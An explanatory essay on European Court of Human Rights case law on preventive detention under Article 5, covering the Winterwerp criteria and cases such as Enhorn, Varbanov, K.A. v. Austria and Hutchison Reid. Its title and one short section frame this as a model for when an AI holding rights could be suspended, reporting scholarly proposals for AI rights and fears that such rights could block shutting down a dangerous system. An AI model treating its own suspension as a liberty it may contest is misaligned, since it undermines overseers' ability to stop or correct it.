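# The Winterwerp criteria and Enhorn v. Sweden: European limits on preventive detention, and what they would require before an AI with rights is suspended

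## What Article 5 allows and forbids

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty that binds European states to respect certain basic rights, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Court) hears complaints that a state has broken it. Article 5 of the Convention protects liberty, meaning freedom from being locked up. Most detention follows a crime or the suspicion of one, but states also detain people for what they may do, when there is no offence to punish. Lawyers call this preventive detention.

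The Court's tests for such confinement come from the cases of two men, neither of whom was serving a sentence. *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979) concerned Frits Winterwerp, who entered a Dutch psychiatric hospital in 1968 under an emergency order. Local courts kept him there year after year while he insisted, according to the judgment, that he had no mental illness and was no danger to anyone. The Court accepted his confinement under Article 5(1). *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005) concerned Eie Enhorn, who carried HIV. In 1995 a Swedish court ordered his isolation in a hospital because it feared that he would infect others. The Court found that this isolation violated Article 5(1).

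### A right with six exceptions

Article 5(1) gives everyone a right to "liberty and security of person". It then forbids states to take that liberty away except in six cases, and even then only under a procedure "prescribed by law". In paraphrase, a state may detain:

- (a) a person whom a competent court has convicted;
- (b) a person who has disobeyed a court order, or who must be made to fulfil a legal obligation;
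- (c) a person whom it reasonably suspects of an offence, in order to bring that person before a judge, or a person whose detention it reasonably considers necessary to prevent an offence or an escape after one;
- (d) a minor, for educational supervision or to bring the minor before the competent authority;
- (e) people who may spread an infectious disease, people of unsound mind, alcoholics, drug addicts and vagrants;
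- (f) a foreigner, to prevent unauthorised entry or with a view to deportation or extradition.

In *Winterwerp* the Court called the list exhaustive and held that its exceptions call for "a narrow interpretation". A government defending a detention must therefore rely on at least one of the six grounds, (a) to (f). Sweden defended Enhorn's isolation under (b) as well as (e), because he had ignored a medical officer's instructions. The Court was satisfied that (e) applied and saw no need to rule on (b).

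A government may not justify detention outside the six grounds listed in Article 5 by arguing that the public interest outweighs the detainee's. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a non-binding digest of case law maintained by the Court's registry, takes this rule from *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017). The Grand Chamber, the 17-judge formation whose rulings carry the most authority, decided that case. Article 5 is stricter than Articles 8 to 11, which cover private life, religion, expression and assembly and allow a broad range of justifications. Under Article 5, public safety counts only within one of the six grounds.

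The interpretation of the grounds listed in Article 5 can still change over time. In *Winterwerp*, the Court declined to fix a definition of "unsound mind" because psychiatry and social attitudes keep changing, but it ruled that a state may not detain someone merely because that person's views or behaviour deviate from prevailing norms. Judge Jean-Paul Costa reasoned similarly about disease in his separate opinion in *Enhorn*, noting that sub-paragraph (e) covers AIDS, although nobody knew of it when the Convention came into force, because the Convention is a "living instrument". An existing ground can therefore apply to new facts, but adding a ground would require amending the treaty.

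### What counts as a deprivation of liberty

Article 5 applies only when the state has deprived someone of liberty. A curfew or a ban on leaving town may merely restrict movement, which Article 2 of Protocol No. 4 covers separately. The difference is one of degree or intensity, so there is no formula for it. The Court starts from the person's concrete situation and considers the type of measure, its duration, its effects and how the authorities carry it out. It reaches its own conclusion, whatever national law calls the measure.

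The Court's guide divides deprivation of liberty into two elements. The objective element is confinement in a particular restricted space for more than a negligible time. Judges ask whether the person could leave, how closely staff supervised and controlled their movements, how isolated they were and what social contact they still had. Handcuffs and cells are not necessary. The Court has considered Article 5 in cases about psychiatric wards, airport transit zones, house arrest and the back of a police car. Enhorn could go outdoors every day with hospital staff and joined them on activities beyond the grounds, yet Sweden agreed that he had been deprived of his liberty. A measure that otherwise looks like detention can still count as detention if it is brief.

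Once a person is lawfully detained, a harsher regime inside the institution normally counts as a change in the conditions of detention, not a new deprivation of liberty under Article 5. The Court took that view in *Munjaz v. the United Kingdom* (2012), a case about a patient's seclusion in a high-security hospital.

The other, subjective element is that the person has not validly consented. The Court has held that the right to liberty is too important for people to lose its protection just because they gave themselves up to detention, especially when the law treats them as incapable of agreeing or refusing. Someone without legal capacity may still understand the situation and agree to it, so legal incapacity alone does not prove a lack of consent.

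A measure that protects the person confined may still be a deprivation of liberty. The authorities' purpose matters only afterwards, when the Court asks whether one of the six grounds covers the case. A government therefore cannot take a locked ward outside Article 5 by calling it care. A state is also responsible when a private party deprives someone of liberty, if the state acquiesces in it or fails to end it. It must take reasonable steps to protect vulnerable people from a detention that the authorities know about or ought to know about.

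### Two layers of lawfulness

Even when the state can name a ground for detaining someone, the detention must also be "lawful", which the Court interprets as two requirements.

Detention must first comply with national law, in both substance and procedure. The European Court of Human Rights does not usually review whether a country has followed its own statutes, but Article 5 refers directly to national law, so a breach of the domestic rules on detention also breaches the Convention. In *G.K. v. Poland* (2004), the Court found a violation because the authorities had missed a statutory deadline for requesting an extension of a detention order. In *Cramesteter v. Italy* (2024), it found a violation because a man had been kept in a psychiatric facility longer than a newer law allowed. The Court is more deferential when domestic law is unclear. Winterwerp complained that a single judge had made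 orders that a chamber of three should have made, but the Court considered the Dutch rule open to argument and did not find a breach on that point.

People must also be able to find the relevant national law and foresee, with legal advice if need be, what may lead to their detention. Clear provisions for ordering and extending detention, time limits, and an effective way to contest it all count in a law's favour. Enhorn argued that the phrases "reasonable cause" and "manifest risk" in the Swedish statute were too vague for anyone to foresee how they would be applied. The Court was satisfied that his detention had a basis in Swedish law, but its reasoning on this point is thin. It described at length how thoroughly the Swedish courts had examined his conduct, which is evidence that they applied the statute carefully but only indirectly answers his complaint about its wording.

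The upper layer is the ban on arbitrariness. A detention can satisfy every domestic rule and still be arbitrary, and the guide collects the usual signs of it:

- the authorities acted in bad faith or used deception;
- the order, or the way officials carried it out, did not genuinely serve the purpose of the ground they relied on;
- the place and conditions of detention had no connection with that ground;
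- the detention was out of proportion to it.

How much each of these matters depends on the kind of detention. For the people in sub-paragraph (e), the Court has emphasised necessity. *Witold Litwa v. Poland* (2000) concerned a man whom the police had taken to a sobering-up centre. The Court held that detention is so serious that a state may use it only after considering less severe measures and finding them insufficient. It drew this last-resort rule from the general ban on arbitrariness, repeated it in *Enhorn*, and built its test for infectious disease on it.

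Judge Costa saw "a degree of hesitation" in the case law between arbitrariness, necessity and proportionality. He could accept that a disproportionate detention is unnecessary and that an unnecessary one borders on the arbitrary, but he wanted the Court to clarify how the three relate, for the sake of legal certainty. His criticism is fair, because a health authority that reads these judgments for guidance will find three overlapping terms for what may be one requirement.

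### Why the Court groups the people in sub-paragraph (e)

Sub-paragraph (e) permits the lawful detention of persons "for the prevention of the spreading of infectious diseases" and of "persons of unsound mind, alcoholics or drug addicts or vagrants". A tuberculosis patient and a vagrant have little in common medically, and the drafters gave no reason in the text for listing them together.

In *Guzzardi v. Italy* (1980), and again in *Enhorn*, the Court explained that a state may detain any of these people for medical reasons, reasons of social policy, or both. From this it inferred that "a predominant reason" for allowing their detention is that they may endanger public safety and that their own interests may also require it.

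The detainee's own interests play a smaller part in that rationale than one might expect. The Court says that those interests may call for detention, but it has not required every detention to benefit the detainee. Its two criteria for detaining carriers of disease concern only the danger to the public and the absence of a milder alternative. Sweden openly told the Court that it had not isolated Enhorn to treat his infection and would never treat HIV by force; it aimed to help him change his attitude and way of life so that the isolation could end. The Court also accepts the confinement of people of unsound mind with no treatment in prospect, as long as the seriousness of their condition and the need to protect them or others justify it.

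The shared rationale explains why Article 5(1)(e) groups these people together, but it doesn't set the tests for detaining them. A person falls under (e) because of an infection, a mental disorder, an addiction or vagrancy. No past offence is necessary, as the Grand Chamber confirmed for mental disorder in *Denis and Irvine v. Belgium* (2021). A state can therefore use (e) against a person who has never harmed anyone, which gives doctors and local officials a large power.

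### The right to have a court decide

Article 5(4), the Convention's version of habeas corpus, is one check on that power. Everyone in detention may bring proceedings in which a court decides "speedily" whether the detention is lawful and orders release if it is not. People detained under (e), such as psychiatric patients and carriers of disease, depend on this provision more than criminal suspects do. Article 5(3) obliges the state to bring a suspect promptly before a judge, but it covers only detention under (c). The text gives people detained under (e) no such guarantee, so they rely on their own right to start proceedings.

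The reviewing body must be independent of the government and the parties, follow a judicial procedure, and have the power to order release, not just recommend it. It need not be an ordinary court. It reviews the detention against the Convention as well as national law. Because a mental condition can change, someone confined in a psychiatric institution for a long time may go back to court at reasonable intervals. The judges must then consider up-to-date medical assessments of the person's health and dangerousness, and may not rely on the events that led to the original order. Periodic review that only the authorities can start is not enough on its own.

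A state can violate Article 5(4) even when the detention itself is lawful under Article 5(1). The case summary *Winterwerp v. Netherlands* records that Winterwerp lost his claim under Article 5(1) but won under Article 5(4), because Dutch law gave mental patients no adequate way to challenge their detention. A public prosecutor had refused three of his four requests for discharge without passing them to a court.

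Two further paragraphs support the right to review. Article 5(2) requires the authorities to tell detainees promptly, in a language they understand, why they are being held, since people cannot contest reasons they do not know. Article 5(5) gives victims of unlawful detention an enforceable right to compensation. When a court orders release, officials may take no more than a few hours to complete the formalities. Disputes about late release still reach the Court. The newest judgment on its *Article 5* page, *Stanton and Bowen v. the United Kingdom* of September 2026, concerns two prisoners whose release was delayed for lack of approved accommodation.

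### Why the question now arises for AI

No AI system holds rights under the Convention today, but some scholars propose legal rights or a legal status for future systems. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for rights as a way to reduce the risk of violent conflict between people and human-level systems whose goals people do not share. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, compare fictional legal personhood, which companies have, with legal identity. Sunstein (2026), in *Does AI Have Rights?*, argues that a system should have legal rights if it can experience emotions, and that otherwise the law might grant them only for instrumental reasons. Others fear that any such right would legally prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system. Human beings have a right to liberty under Article 5, yet states may still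 confine some of them before they have done any harm, provided that the confinement meets conditions a court can check.

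## A disorder shown by objective medical expertise

The conditions for confining a person of unsound mind come from *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands*. Winterwerp had apparently suffered severe brain damage in an accident, and he spent more than five months of 1967 in a psychiatric hospital as a voluntary patient. In May 1968 he stole documents from the local registry office. The police detained him, and he lay naked on a bed in his cell. The mayor of Amersfoort committed him to a psychiatric hospital under an emergency procedure. At the time, a mayor had to consult a doctor first only if circumstances allowed. The order was valid for three weeks, and the public prosecutor extended it.

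In June, Winterwerp's wife asked the District Court to authorise his detention in his own interests and those of public order. She attached a declaration that a general practitioner had written the day the doctor first examined him. It described a schizophrenic with "imaginary and Utopian ideas" who was destroying himself and his family and could not be left at large for the time being. The judge could have heard Winterwerp and sought expert advice but did neither, and granted the application on the day it was dated.

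In December 1968 the Regional Court made a one-year order, which the courts renewed annually until at least December 1977. They relied on the records of the doctor treating Winterwerp and on a short declaration, which in several years was identical to the previous one. No court heard him before making or renewing an order, and nobody told him about the proceedings or their outcome. He did speak to a court once, in February 1969, about his first request for discharge. The hospital let him live outside at least four times, once for nine months, but readmitted him each time, for example because he had not followed the prescribed treatment.

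### How the detention could be lawful when the procedure was not

In 1979 the Court found no violation of Article 5(1), but it found violations of Article 5(4) and of Article 6(1), the right to a fair hearing when someone's civil rights are at stake.

Under Article 5(1), the Court asked whether the Netherlands had a permitted reason to detain Winterwerp and had followed its own law. The medical records described schizophrenic and paranoid reactions, and several fairly serious acts whose consequences he did not appreciate. The Court had "no reason whatsoever to doubt" that this evidence was objective and reliable. It also required an appropriate authority to order and carry out the detention, and found that the Dutch statute ensured this. It excused a renewal issued two weeks after the previous order expired, because the prosecutor had applied in time.

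Article 5(4) also entitled Winterwerp to contest his detention before a court. The burgomaster and the prosecutor were not courts, and although the Dutch judges were independent, the law did not oblige them to hear him. The Dutch government argued that a court need not hear someone whose illness, according to objective medical advice, leaves him unable to say anything relevant. The Court disagreed, holding that mental illness may change how a person exercises the right to be heard, for instance through a representative, but cannot justify "impairing the very essence of the right". The government also argued that Winterwerp could have hired a lawyer while on leave. The Court answered that people committed for mental disorder need not find a lawyer themselves before they can go to court.

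The Article 6(1) violation concerned Winterwerp's property. Under Dutch law he lost the capacity to manage it as soon as he entered the hospital, so he could not sell anything or use his bank account. The Court treated this as a decision about his civil rights, and he had not had a hearing on it.

The two halves of the judgment are legally consistent, since a state can have a good reason to detain someone and still deny that person a proper chance to dispute it. But the finding on Article 5(1) is hard to accept as a finding about evidence. The Court called the medical reports reliable although Winterwerp had no opportunity to challenge them, and a hearing is one of the main ways to discover that a report is wrong. The Court has since narrowed this gap. According to its guide to Article 5, sub-paragraph (e) itself now requires a fair procedure with effective guarantees against arbitrariness,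 so a procedure as poor as Winterwerp's can violate Article 5(1) too.

### The three Winterwerp criteria

In a single paragraph of *Winterwerp*, the Court set out three conditions that a state must meet before it detains someone as a person of unsound mind:

1. Except in an emergency, the authorities must reliably show that the person is of unsound mind. They have to establish "a true mental disorder" before the competent national authority, and this calls for objective medical expertise.
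2. The disorder must be of a kind or degree that warrants compulsory confinement.
3. Continued confinement is valid only while such a disorder persists.

Lawyers call these the Winterwerp criteria. They are minimum conditions, so a detention that fails one is unlawful even if it meets the other two. The Court still applies them in almost the same words, most recently in *K.A. v. Austria* (2026), a case about a violent father and a severe test of the first criterion.

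The first criterion requires that the person has a true mental disorder and that someone with the right expertise has diagnosed it on a sound basis.

### Why "unsound mind" has no definition

The Court still leaves "unsound mind" undefined so that its meaning can change with psychiatry and society. Since 1979 it has added that the term has an autonomous meaning under the Convention, independent of national law. A parliament therefore cannot widen the power to detain by calling more people mentally ill. A state's statutes do not have to use the Convention's vocabulary. In *K.A.* the Court said that the national courts must have established a true mental disorder, whatever their own law calls it. The disorder must also be serious enough to require treatment in an institution for mental health patients.

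An undefined term in a law that permits detention is dangerous because officials could apply it to dissidents, eccentrics or people who embarrass their families. In *Winterwerp*, the Court set an outer limit by ruling that people cannot be detained merely for deviant views or behaviour. It based this limit on the narrow reading that Article 5(1) requires, the article's purpose of preventing arbitrary detention, and the importance of liberty in a democratic society.

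This limit rules out some grounds for finding a disorder but gives judges no test for recognising one. Strange behaviour is often the main evidence of a mental disorder, as it was for Winterwerp, but the same behaviour in someone else may be mere nonconformity, and judges are not trained to tell the difference. Their decisions therefore depend heavily on the medical evidence, and most later disputes concern who gave it, when, and on what basis.

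### A medical opinion before detention

*Varbanov v. Bulgaria* (2000) concerned a detention without any prior medical opinion. Dimitar Varbanov, a retired economist in Sofia, had a quarrel with a business associate that led to five sets of court proceedings. Varbanov wrote to him that "the axe" was the only way to get his money back. The associate complained to the district prosecutor that Varbanov was mentally ill and dangerous. A police officer who interviewed Varbanov reported that he seemed to have mental problems and was likely to carry out his threats. Meanwhile, a psychiatric clinic had examined Varbanov at his own request, to confirm that he could make a will, and had certified him as mentally healthy.

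In January 1995 the prosecutor ordered the police to take him by force to a psychiatric hospital for a twenty-day examination. They did so seven months later. Staff sedated him, and he developed pneumonia. He was transferred in critical condition to a general hospital, where for a time he had to stay in his room and staff tied him to his bed at night. Three experts who had examined him during the confinement then diagnosed a paranoid psychosis and recommended compulsory treatment, but a court dismissed the prosecutor's request for it. By then another doctor had again found him healthy.

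The Court's information note on *Varbanov* records a violation of Article 5(1) because the detention had no basis in Bulgarian law and the authorities had not obtained medical evidence of mental illness. It also records a violation of Article 5(4) because Varbanov could not ask a court to review the prosecutor's order. Mental Health Law Online's *Kepenerov v Bulgaria* summarises a 2003 judgment about a man whom a prosecutor had detained for a month, also without legal power or a prior medical assessment. The Court awarded him €2,000.

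Varbanov's prosecutor wanted him in hospital to find out whether he was ill. That aim is understandable, but the first criterion requires medical evidence of a disorder before detention. A suspicion of illness is not medical evidence, even if a police officer shares it. The Court now holds categorically that a detention does not comply with Article 5(1)(e) if the authorities order it without seeking a medical expert's opinion, and its guide cites *Ruiz Rivera v. Switzerland* (2014) for this rule.

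### What makes the opinion objective

A doctor's signature alone is not enough. The Court generally lets national authorities judge whether a particular doctor is qualified, but there are exceptions, which *K.A.* summarises. In particular, the Court has required a psychiatrist to carry out the assessment if the person has no history of mental disorder. It has sometimes also required an expert from outside the institution. The general practitioner's 1968 declaration would therefore be a weak basis for a first committal today, though Winterwerp did have a psychiatric history.

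The opinion must also describe the person's present state. The decisive date is the day the authorities order the detention, and an assessment that was sound a few years earlier may no longer be true by then. The Court's guide, citing *Kadusic v. Switzerland* (2018), requires reports to be "sufficiently recent", which depends on the circumstances rather than on a fixed time limit. In *K.A.* neither side disputed reports that were about three and five months old.

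Independence is the least settled part of the requirement. The Dutch courts relied for years on the doctors who were treating Winterwerp, and the Court did not object. The Netherlands itself saw a problem with this, and from 1972 its law required the declaration for a first court order to come from a psychiatrist who was not treating the patient. Treating doctors know their patients best, but they may find it hard to say that their treatment is no longer necessary or that an earlier diagnosis was mistaken. The Court has not set a general rule that the opinion must come from an outside expert. It asks in each case whether the assessment was objective, so national authorities are unsure when they need a second doctor.

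Finally, a judge who orders detention remains responsible for it and may not simply adopt the expert's opinion. According to the guide, the competent authority must examine expert advice strictly and decide for itself whether the person has a mental disorder.

### Emergencies

The first criterion has an exception for emergencies, such as the one that led to a patient's recall in *X v. the United Kingdom* (1981). X had struck a workmate in the mouth with a heavy spanner, and after his conviction in 1968 he was sent to Broadmoor, a secure hospital. He left in 1971 on condition that he live at home, see a probation officer and attend a psychiatric clinic. For almost three years he committed no offence, and he found steady work. He was reported to be still mentally disordered, but nobody responsible for him saw a reason to recall him.

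On a Friday in April 1974, X's wife told the probation officer that her earlier reports had been too favourable. She said that X was deluded, threatening and drinking heavily, and that she planned to leave him the next day and was afraid to spend the night in the house. The probation officer called the doctor in charge at Broadmoor, who knew that X could be violent under stress. Because the probation officer believed the wife's account, the doctor did not check it before advising the Home Secretary, who ordered X's immediate recall. The police took X into custody that afternoon.

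A doctor advised on X's recall without first examining him, relying on his frightened wife's unverified account. Waiting for a full report might have left her in danger overnight, but treating the telephone advice as final could have cost X his liberty indefinitely on her word alone. The emergency exception postpones the medical evidence in such situations. In *K.A.* the Court said that in urgent cases, or after an arrest for violent behaviour, the authorities may obtain the opinion immediately after the arrest.

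That is stricter than the Court's approach in 1979. In *Winterwerp* it accepted that the theft and the scene in the cell justified an emergency confinement. Although it felt "some hesitation" about letting that confinement last six weeks, a period hard to reconcile with "immediately", it did not consider this long enough to make the detention unlawful.

### People who refuse to be examined

A psychiatrist normally examines the patient, and a patient can refuse. If a refusal always prevented detention, the people most convinced that nothing was wrong with them could never be confined, but if it removed the need for medical evidence, the authorities could detain anyone who distrusted psychiatrists. Varbanov, who distrusted them, was twice invited to an examination. He replied that he would come only if an international commission were set up, and called the hospital a "department of the State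 security police".

When there is no other possibility, the Court requires a medical expert to at least assess the person's actual state of mental health from the case file. Without that, the authorities have not reliably shown a disorder. The Court's guide cites *Constancia v. the Netherlands* (2015) as a case in which the Court accepted other existing information in place of an examination. Before sending the police, Bulgaria's prosecutor could have asked a psychiatrist to read the file on Varbanov, which included the police report, his letters and the certificate of good health.

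An assessment based only on the file is weaker evidence than an examination, because the file may be old and much of it may come from people who want the person detained. The Court accepts it because otherwise patients could block medical evidence by refusing to be examined. It became clear in 2026 how much weight such an assessment can bear.

### The "family tyrant": *K.A. v. Austria*

In December 2021 an Austrian court convicted K.A. of violence against his wife and four children over many years. It sentenced him to eight years in prison and ordered him confined in an institution for mentally ill offenders, which Austria now calls a forensic-therapeutic centre. Austrian law allows both when the offender was responsible for the crime but acted under the influence of a severe mental disorder. Confinement comes first and counts towards the prison sentence, but it has no fixed end and can outlast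 the sentence.

According to the judgment, the prosecution's expert, a psychiatrist who headed a forensic department at a university hospital, found it "practically impossible" to examine K.A. because he evaded her questions. Using the ICD, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, she could diagnose only alcohol abuse and an accentuated personality structure or suspected personality disorder. She added that if the court believed the children, K.A. was a classic family tyrant who was highly narcissistic, set on domination within the family, sadistic and incapable of empathy. She wrote that these were not personality disorders in the narrower sense but deeply rooted, dysfunctional convictions. She considered it highly probable that he would seriously injure or kill the children who had testified against him. The court believed the children and so adopted her conclusion.

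When K.A. applied for release in 2023, he submitted a private report by a psychiatrist and a psychologist. They diagnosed a suspected mild intellectual disability and an adjustment disorder caused by the confinement. They objected that "family tyrant" was not a category in any psychiatric classification, and they believed that Austrian law now required such a category. The review court commissioned the same expert as before. She saw K.A. again, this time without an interpreter, and did not change her conclusion. The court extended the confinement in February 2024.

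K.A. argued in Strasbourg that a bad character is not a mental disorder. The Court found no violation of Article 5(1) or 5(4), for these reasons:

- Where an examination is impossible, an expert assessment based on the file is both necessary and sufficient. The trial court had explained thoroughly why it believed the children, on whose evidence the diagnosis depended.
- The private experts had disputed the diagnosis chiefly because it matched no recognised category, and the Austrian courts had held that their law did not require a match.
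- The Convention does not require one either, because "unsound mind" has an autonomous and evolving meaning. A diagnosis need not correspond to the ICD or to the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual.
- K.A.'s condition was serious enough to be a true disorder, given more than ten years of violence and the personality structure that the Austrian courts saw as its cause.
- Nothing in the documents showed that the missing interpreter had prevented a meaningful examination. K.A. understood some German, and the expert already knew him.

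Few people will regret that the children were safer, and the case was far from a detention for unusual opinions. An independent court had convicted K.A. of serious crimes after a trial, and the judgment would not support confining a man for patriarchal beliefs alone. The Court also noted that sub-paragraph (a), which allows detention after conviction, might have covered the confinement, but it did not need to decide this.

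The reasoning is still troubling because it treats the violence as proof of the disorder and the disorder as the explanation for the violence. If that is enough, it is hard to say which persistently violent people do not have a true mental disorder. The expert herself had described convictions, which are views, yet in applying Article 5 the judges did not discuss the *Winterwerp* rule against detaining people for deviant views or behaviour. That rule was the obvious place to test K.A.'s argument. The judges' use of the evolving meaning of "unsound mind" is also surprising. If the term follows developments in psychiatry, the profession's own manuals are good evidence of where psychiatry now stands. A diagnosis outside them may be right, since they are incomplete and written for clinicians, not judges. But a court should then ask the expert to explain why the condition is an illness at all,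 and the judgment does not clearly require that.

### How far the Court defers to national courts

The Court leaves the first assessment of medical evidence to the national authorities, which have what it calls "a certain discretion", particularly over the merits of clinical diagnoses, and then reviews their decisions. Its deference has a condition, as *B.M. v. Spain* (2025) shows.

In May 2021 B.M., a 57-year-old man in Madrid, put up a political poster at work. A colleague took it down, and the confrontation escalated until emergency services and the police arrived. Hospital doctors recorded delusional ideas and transferred him to a psychiatric hospital, which admitted him against his will early on a Saturday. Doctors had treated him for stress and anxiety in earlier years but had never diagnosed him with a mental illness. The hospital's diagnosis was "psychotic symptomatology to be determined".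 The admission report noted that he repeatedly asked for his lawyer.

On the Tuesday a judge heard B.M. by Zoom, which the Court's Article 5 page attributes to the COVID-19 pandemic. A court-appointed doctor was at the court's end of the call. Nothing in the record showed that the doctor had met B.M., examined him or asked him a question. As a report, the doctor handwrote an entry on a printed form, repeating the hospital's provisional diagnosis and adding that B.M. needed to stay in hospital for a proper one. B.M. had no lawyer. The public prosecutor, whose opinion was compulsory, did not meet him or attend the hearing, and did not mention his situation in her written statement. The judge approved the committal for as long as the doctors considered it necessary. The hospital released him ten days later.

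The Court found a violation of Article 5(1)(e). It accepted that B.M. might have needed urgent attention and that a medical opinion could follow the admission, and it did not object to the use of a video hearing in itself. But it doubted that a court could approve a committal on a report like this one. The doctor had said that B.M. should stay for a diagnosis, while the judge wrote that B.M. already had a diagnosed mental illness and did not explain why outpatient treatment was impossible. The judge had also not found out whether B.M. wanted a lawyer, although the admission report contained the answer. The Court based the violation on all these defects together, so it left open whether a remote assessment would have been enough if the expert had questioned the patient. Spain had to pay B.M. €5,000 for distress.

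The Court defers to national authorities only if it is satisfied that they have examined the relevant issues thoroughly, and it requires "very weighty reasons" for restricting the rights of people with mental disorders. This explains why Austria won K.A.'s case although the diagnosis was unclassified, and why Spain lost B.M.'s case, in which the diagnosis was unfinished. At K.A.'s trial, the expert answered questions from the court and both sides. The private experts could comment on her second report, and K.A. had a lawyer at the review hearing. The paperwork in B.M.'s case amounted to a few minutes' work, and he had no one to dispute it for him.

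The condition protects people much better against careless judges than against mistaken psychiatrists. The Court can see from a file that nobody examined a patient or that a judge misread a report. When a well-qualified expert gives a wrong diagnosis and a national court accepts it after a proper hearing, the Court has far less evidence of the error and is likely to accept the diagnosis too.

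## A disorder serious enough to confine, for only as long as it lasts

Most people with a diagnosed mental disorder do not need to be confined for anyone's safety, so the Court requires more than a reliable diagnosis. Under the second Winterwerp criterion, the disorder must be of a kind or degree that warrants compulsory confinement. Under the third, the state may continue the confinement only while such a disorder persists.

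### Treatment or control

In *Winterwerp* (1979), the Court did not explain how serious a disorder has to be. It noted that Dutch courts in practice authorised confinement only if the disorder made someone an actual danger to himself or to others, and it considered this compatible with the Convention. Under later judgments, confinement may be necessary because a person needs therapy, medication or other clinical treatment, or because he needs control and supervision to prevent harm. Either reason is enough. *Hutchison Reid v. the United Kingdom* (2003), for example, concerned a man who could not be treated, in the opinion of most of the psychiatrists who testified about him.

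Alexander Hutchison Reid was 17 when he pleaded guilty to culpable homicide, roughly the Scottish equivalent of manslaughter, in 1967. Two psychiatrists testified that he had a "mental deficiency", and the court sent him to a mental hospital without limit of time. By 1980 doctors had dropped that diagnosis, and the only medical basis for holding him was a psychopathic or anti-social personality disorder. He moved to an open hospital in 1985. The next year he assaulted and tried to abduct an eight-year-old child, and received three months in prison. On the day he left prison, the authorities returned him to the secure State hospital under the 1967 order.

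By then, Scottish law allowed a hospital to admit someone with Hutchison Reid's type of disorder only if treatment was likely to alleviate it or prevent it from getting worse. In 1994 he asked the sheriff, a local judge, to release him because he was untreatable. All seven psychiatrists who gave evidence agreed that he had the disorder, but most thought the hospital had not alleviated it and never would. The sheriff nevertheless refused, relying on the doctor in charge, who reported that Hutchison Reid controlled his anger better and was less physically aggressive in the hospital's structured setting. An appeal court overturned this decision in 1997, but the House of Lords restored it in 1998, ruling that treatment can meet the test even if it relieves only the symptoms.

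Hutchison Reid argued before the Court in Strasbourg that this kind of treatment was indistinguishable from containment. The Court held that Article 5(1)(e) does not require a disorder to be treatable. It found nothing arbitrary in the refusal to release him, because his disorder made him abnormally aggressive and the sheriff had found a very high risk that he would commit another offence, probably a sexual one.

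A contrary ruling would have been strange, because it would have required the state to release dangerous patients precisely when medicine could do least for them. But under the ruling, a great deal depends on the diagnosis. The judgment quotes a 1999 inquiry into the personality disorder unit at Ashworth, a secure hospital in England. The inquiry found that the legal definition of psychopathic disorder was so loose that almost any violent offender could "slip into this category", and that chance largely determined who received the diagnosis and a hospital order. Hutchison Reid's hospital order had no end date, unlike most prison sentences. The Court did not discuss the inquiry's findings in its reasoning.

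### A care home in the mountains

In *Stanev v. Bulgaria* (2012), the Grand Chamber considered the case of a man who was ill but whom nobody had shown to be dangerous. A Bulgarian court had partially removed Rusi Stanev's legal capacity because of his mental disorder, and an official became his guardian. Six days after her appointment, without having met him, she asked social services to place him in a home for people with mental disorders. In December 2002 an ambulance took him to a remote home in the mountains, about 400 kilometres from Ruse, the city where he later spent his leave. He was still living in the home more than eight years later.

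Bulgaria argued that the home was a social service for Stanev, who had nowhere to live and could not work. He could walk to the nearest village only with permission, and the management kept his identity papers and decided whether he could take leave. The Court held that this deprived him of his liberty, and that it was unlawful even under Bulgarian law because he had never agreed to the placement.

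The Court then applied the Winterwerp criteria. The only psychiatric report was more than two years old when Stanev entered the home. An expert had written it to help a court decide on his legal capacity, so it did not cover whether he needed to live in an institution. Some witnesses had said that he became aggressive when he drank, but the Court did not accept this as proof of danger, and the authorities had reported no violence at the home. The Court accepted that a person's welfare may count alongside the medical evidence, but said that a need for housing and assistance must not automatically lead to confinement.

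Stanev's detention also failed the persistence requirement. A psychiatrist supervised him at the home but was not responsible for regularly assessing whether he still had to be there, and Bulgarian law did not provide for such an assessment.

### Recovery and release

The authorities can sometimes delay releasing a patient who has recovered, although the persistence criterion, taken literally, would require release that day. The Court made this clear in *Johnson v. the United Kingdom* (1997). In June 1989 a Mental Health Review Tribunal, the body that reviewed psychiatric detention in England and Wales, found that Johnson no longer had the mental illness for which he had been confined. But he had a history of unprovoked violence, and the tribunal wanted him to live in a supervised hostel for a time. It ordered his discharge but deferred it until a hostel had a place for him. The authorities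 never found one, and he remained in hospital until January 1993.

The Court accepted the tribunal's caution. According to the headnote in Mental Health Law Online's *Johnson v UK*, a finding of recovery did not oblige the authorities to discharge Johnson immediately and unconditionally. The tribunal needed flexibility to consider the interests of both Johnson and the community. But the Court found a violation of Article 5(1) because nothing in the system ensured that the deferral of his discharge would end. The Council of Europe's *Johnson and Kolanis v the United Kingdom* (2010) emphasises the lack of safeguards against unreasonable delay.

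According to a passage of the judgment in the Global Health and Human Rights Database, the delay became so long because Johnson could not ask the tribunal to reconsider the hostel condition between annual reviews. During that time, the tribunal also could not check on the search for a hostel or change its order if the search failed. The responsible minister could have referred the case back at any time, but this was unlikely in practice, since in January 1993 the authorities still opposed Johnson's release on the ground that he had not met the hostel condition.

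*Johnson* is a sensible compromise, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording of the third criterion. If confinement depends on a disorder to be valid, it is not obvious what makes it valid once the disorder has gone. The Court tolerates a transitional period and has not fixed its length. *Psychiatric Commitment* (Niveau, Jantzi and Godet, 2021), a survey of the Court's case law by forensic doctors in Geneva, describes the margin as narrow. It cites *Luberti v. Italy* (1984) for the principle that the authorities may take a short time to examine whether to end a detention, and *R.L. and M.-J.D. v. France* (2004) for the principle that they may not prolong it for administrative reasons.

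### Who has to prove that the disorder persists

Hutchison Reid lost his main complaint but won under Article 5(4), because Scottish law had required him to prove that he no longer met the conditions for detention. The sheriff had concluded only that Reid had not shown that he did not have a disorder that justified keeping him in hospital. The Court held that the authorities must prove that someone meets the conditions for detention, both at the start and whenever the person asks for release.

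The United Kingdom objected that the burden of proof matters only if a judge cannot reach a firm conclusion from the evidence. The Court agreed that the burden had probably made no difference to the sheriff's findings on the disorder and the danger. But Scottish law also required the disorder to be treatable, and the experts disagreed about that, so the burden could have influenced the result. The Court also found that the proceedings had taken too long, from Hutchison Reid's application for release in April 1994 to the House of Lords' final decision in December 1998. He received €2,000 for both violations.

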